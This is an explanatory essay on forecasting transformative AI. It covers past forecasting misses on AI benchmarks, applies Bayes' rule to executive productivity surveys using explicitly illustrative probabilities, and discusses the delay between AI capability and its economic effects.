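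Forecasters have badly underestimated AI on some tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the result was 50%. The signed error was −37 points, and the realisation ratio was about 7.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results in July 2025. The forecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' was about 0.84 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

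People remember these misses better than the forecasts that came out right. The misses also all concern mathematics, where AI has done especially well. The experts who answered the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey made the opposite mistake and expected driverless cars too early.

Still, people have tended to underestimate what AI would soon be able to do in tests, and to overestimate how soon it would change business and road transport. Both errors would follow if capabilities took longer to affect the economy than people assume. Someone who noticed only one error and adjusted their whole timeline to correct it would make the other worse.

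### How far should a survey move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to keep the surveys in proportion. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. After new evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event is not coming. Evidence that is about equally likely either way has a ratio near 1 and hardly changes the forecast.

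Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. She then reads that executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. She thinks there was a 60% chance of a result like this if transformative AI is coming by 2035, and a 75% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, and the new odds are:

0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34

Her forecast falls from 30% to 26%. All of these probabilities, including those in the table, are invented and serve only to illustrate the method.

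| Evidence | Chance if it arrives by 2035 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | The 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives expect a gain of 1.4% | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 26% |
| The same result, for a reader who finds it more telling | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 15% |
| Half of executives choose the top answer | 10% | 2% | 5 | 68% |
| AI research at a leading company doubles in speed | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 52% |

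The ratio in the top row is close to 1 because executives would probably have given much the same answers whether or not transformative AI is coming by 2035. The question covers only existing firms and the years up to 2028, and its highest answer option is low. To halve the forecast, a reader would have to believe that these answers were about two and a half times as likely if transformative AI is not coming by 2035 as if it is.

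A surprising survey result can still matter. If half of all executives expected gains above 5%, that would justify a large update to timelines, because so few chose that answer before.

The same survey is more relevant to a forecast of transformative AI by the end of 2028, since it covers exactly that period. A forecaster who started at 10% and used a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would end up at about 5%.

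Executives in different surveys share many of their errors, so each similar survey after the first should change the estimate much less. Treating three surveys with a ratio of 0.8 each as independent would lower the 30% too far, to 18%.

### Measuring the delay

Surveys of executives are more useful for a different part of the forecast:

date of economic effect = date of capability + delay

Tests of AI and evidence from AI companies help estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. Evidence about how long firms will then take to use it should come from the firms themselves. Someone who expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2030, and thinks firms will need 3 to 15 years to make full use of it, expects the economic effect between 2033 and 2045. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if the 2030 date were certain.

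Text generation gives a rough idea of the delay so far. About three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of firms in the four panels used AI to generate text, but only 11% reported that AI of any kind had affected their productivity. So at the typical firm, the delay before a noticeable effect on productivity is already more than three years, and its full length is still unknown.

The delay for future AI could be shorter. An agent that can take over a whole job requires less work from the staff around it than a chatbot does, and it may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. New firms also have no old routines to change. On the other hand, a firm that wants to replace its accountants with AI has to satisfy auditors, regulators and perhaps a union, none of whom had to approve a chatbot for drafting emails.

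Central banks could track this because their panels survey the same firms repeatedly. They could ask firms that report no effect for the main reason, such as mistakes by the AI, its cost, a lack of trained staff, objections from customers or regulators, or a delay in reorganising work. If fewer firms blame mistakes as AI improves, but just as many report no effect, slow reorganisation is the likelier cause and the disappointing gains are a poor reason to expect transformative AI late. If mistakes remain the most common answer, the case for long timelines is stronger than it looks now.

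The panels should also split the top answer into several bands, such as 5% to 20%, 20% to 100% and more than 100%. Executives could then report a transformation if one began, though almost nobody may choose the highest band at first.
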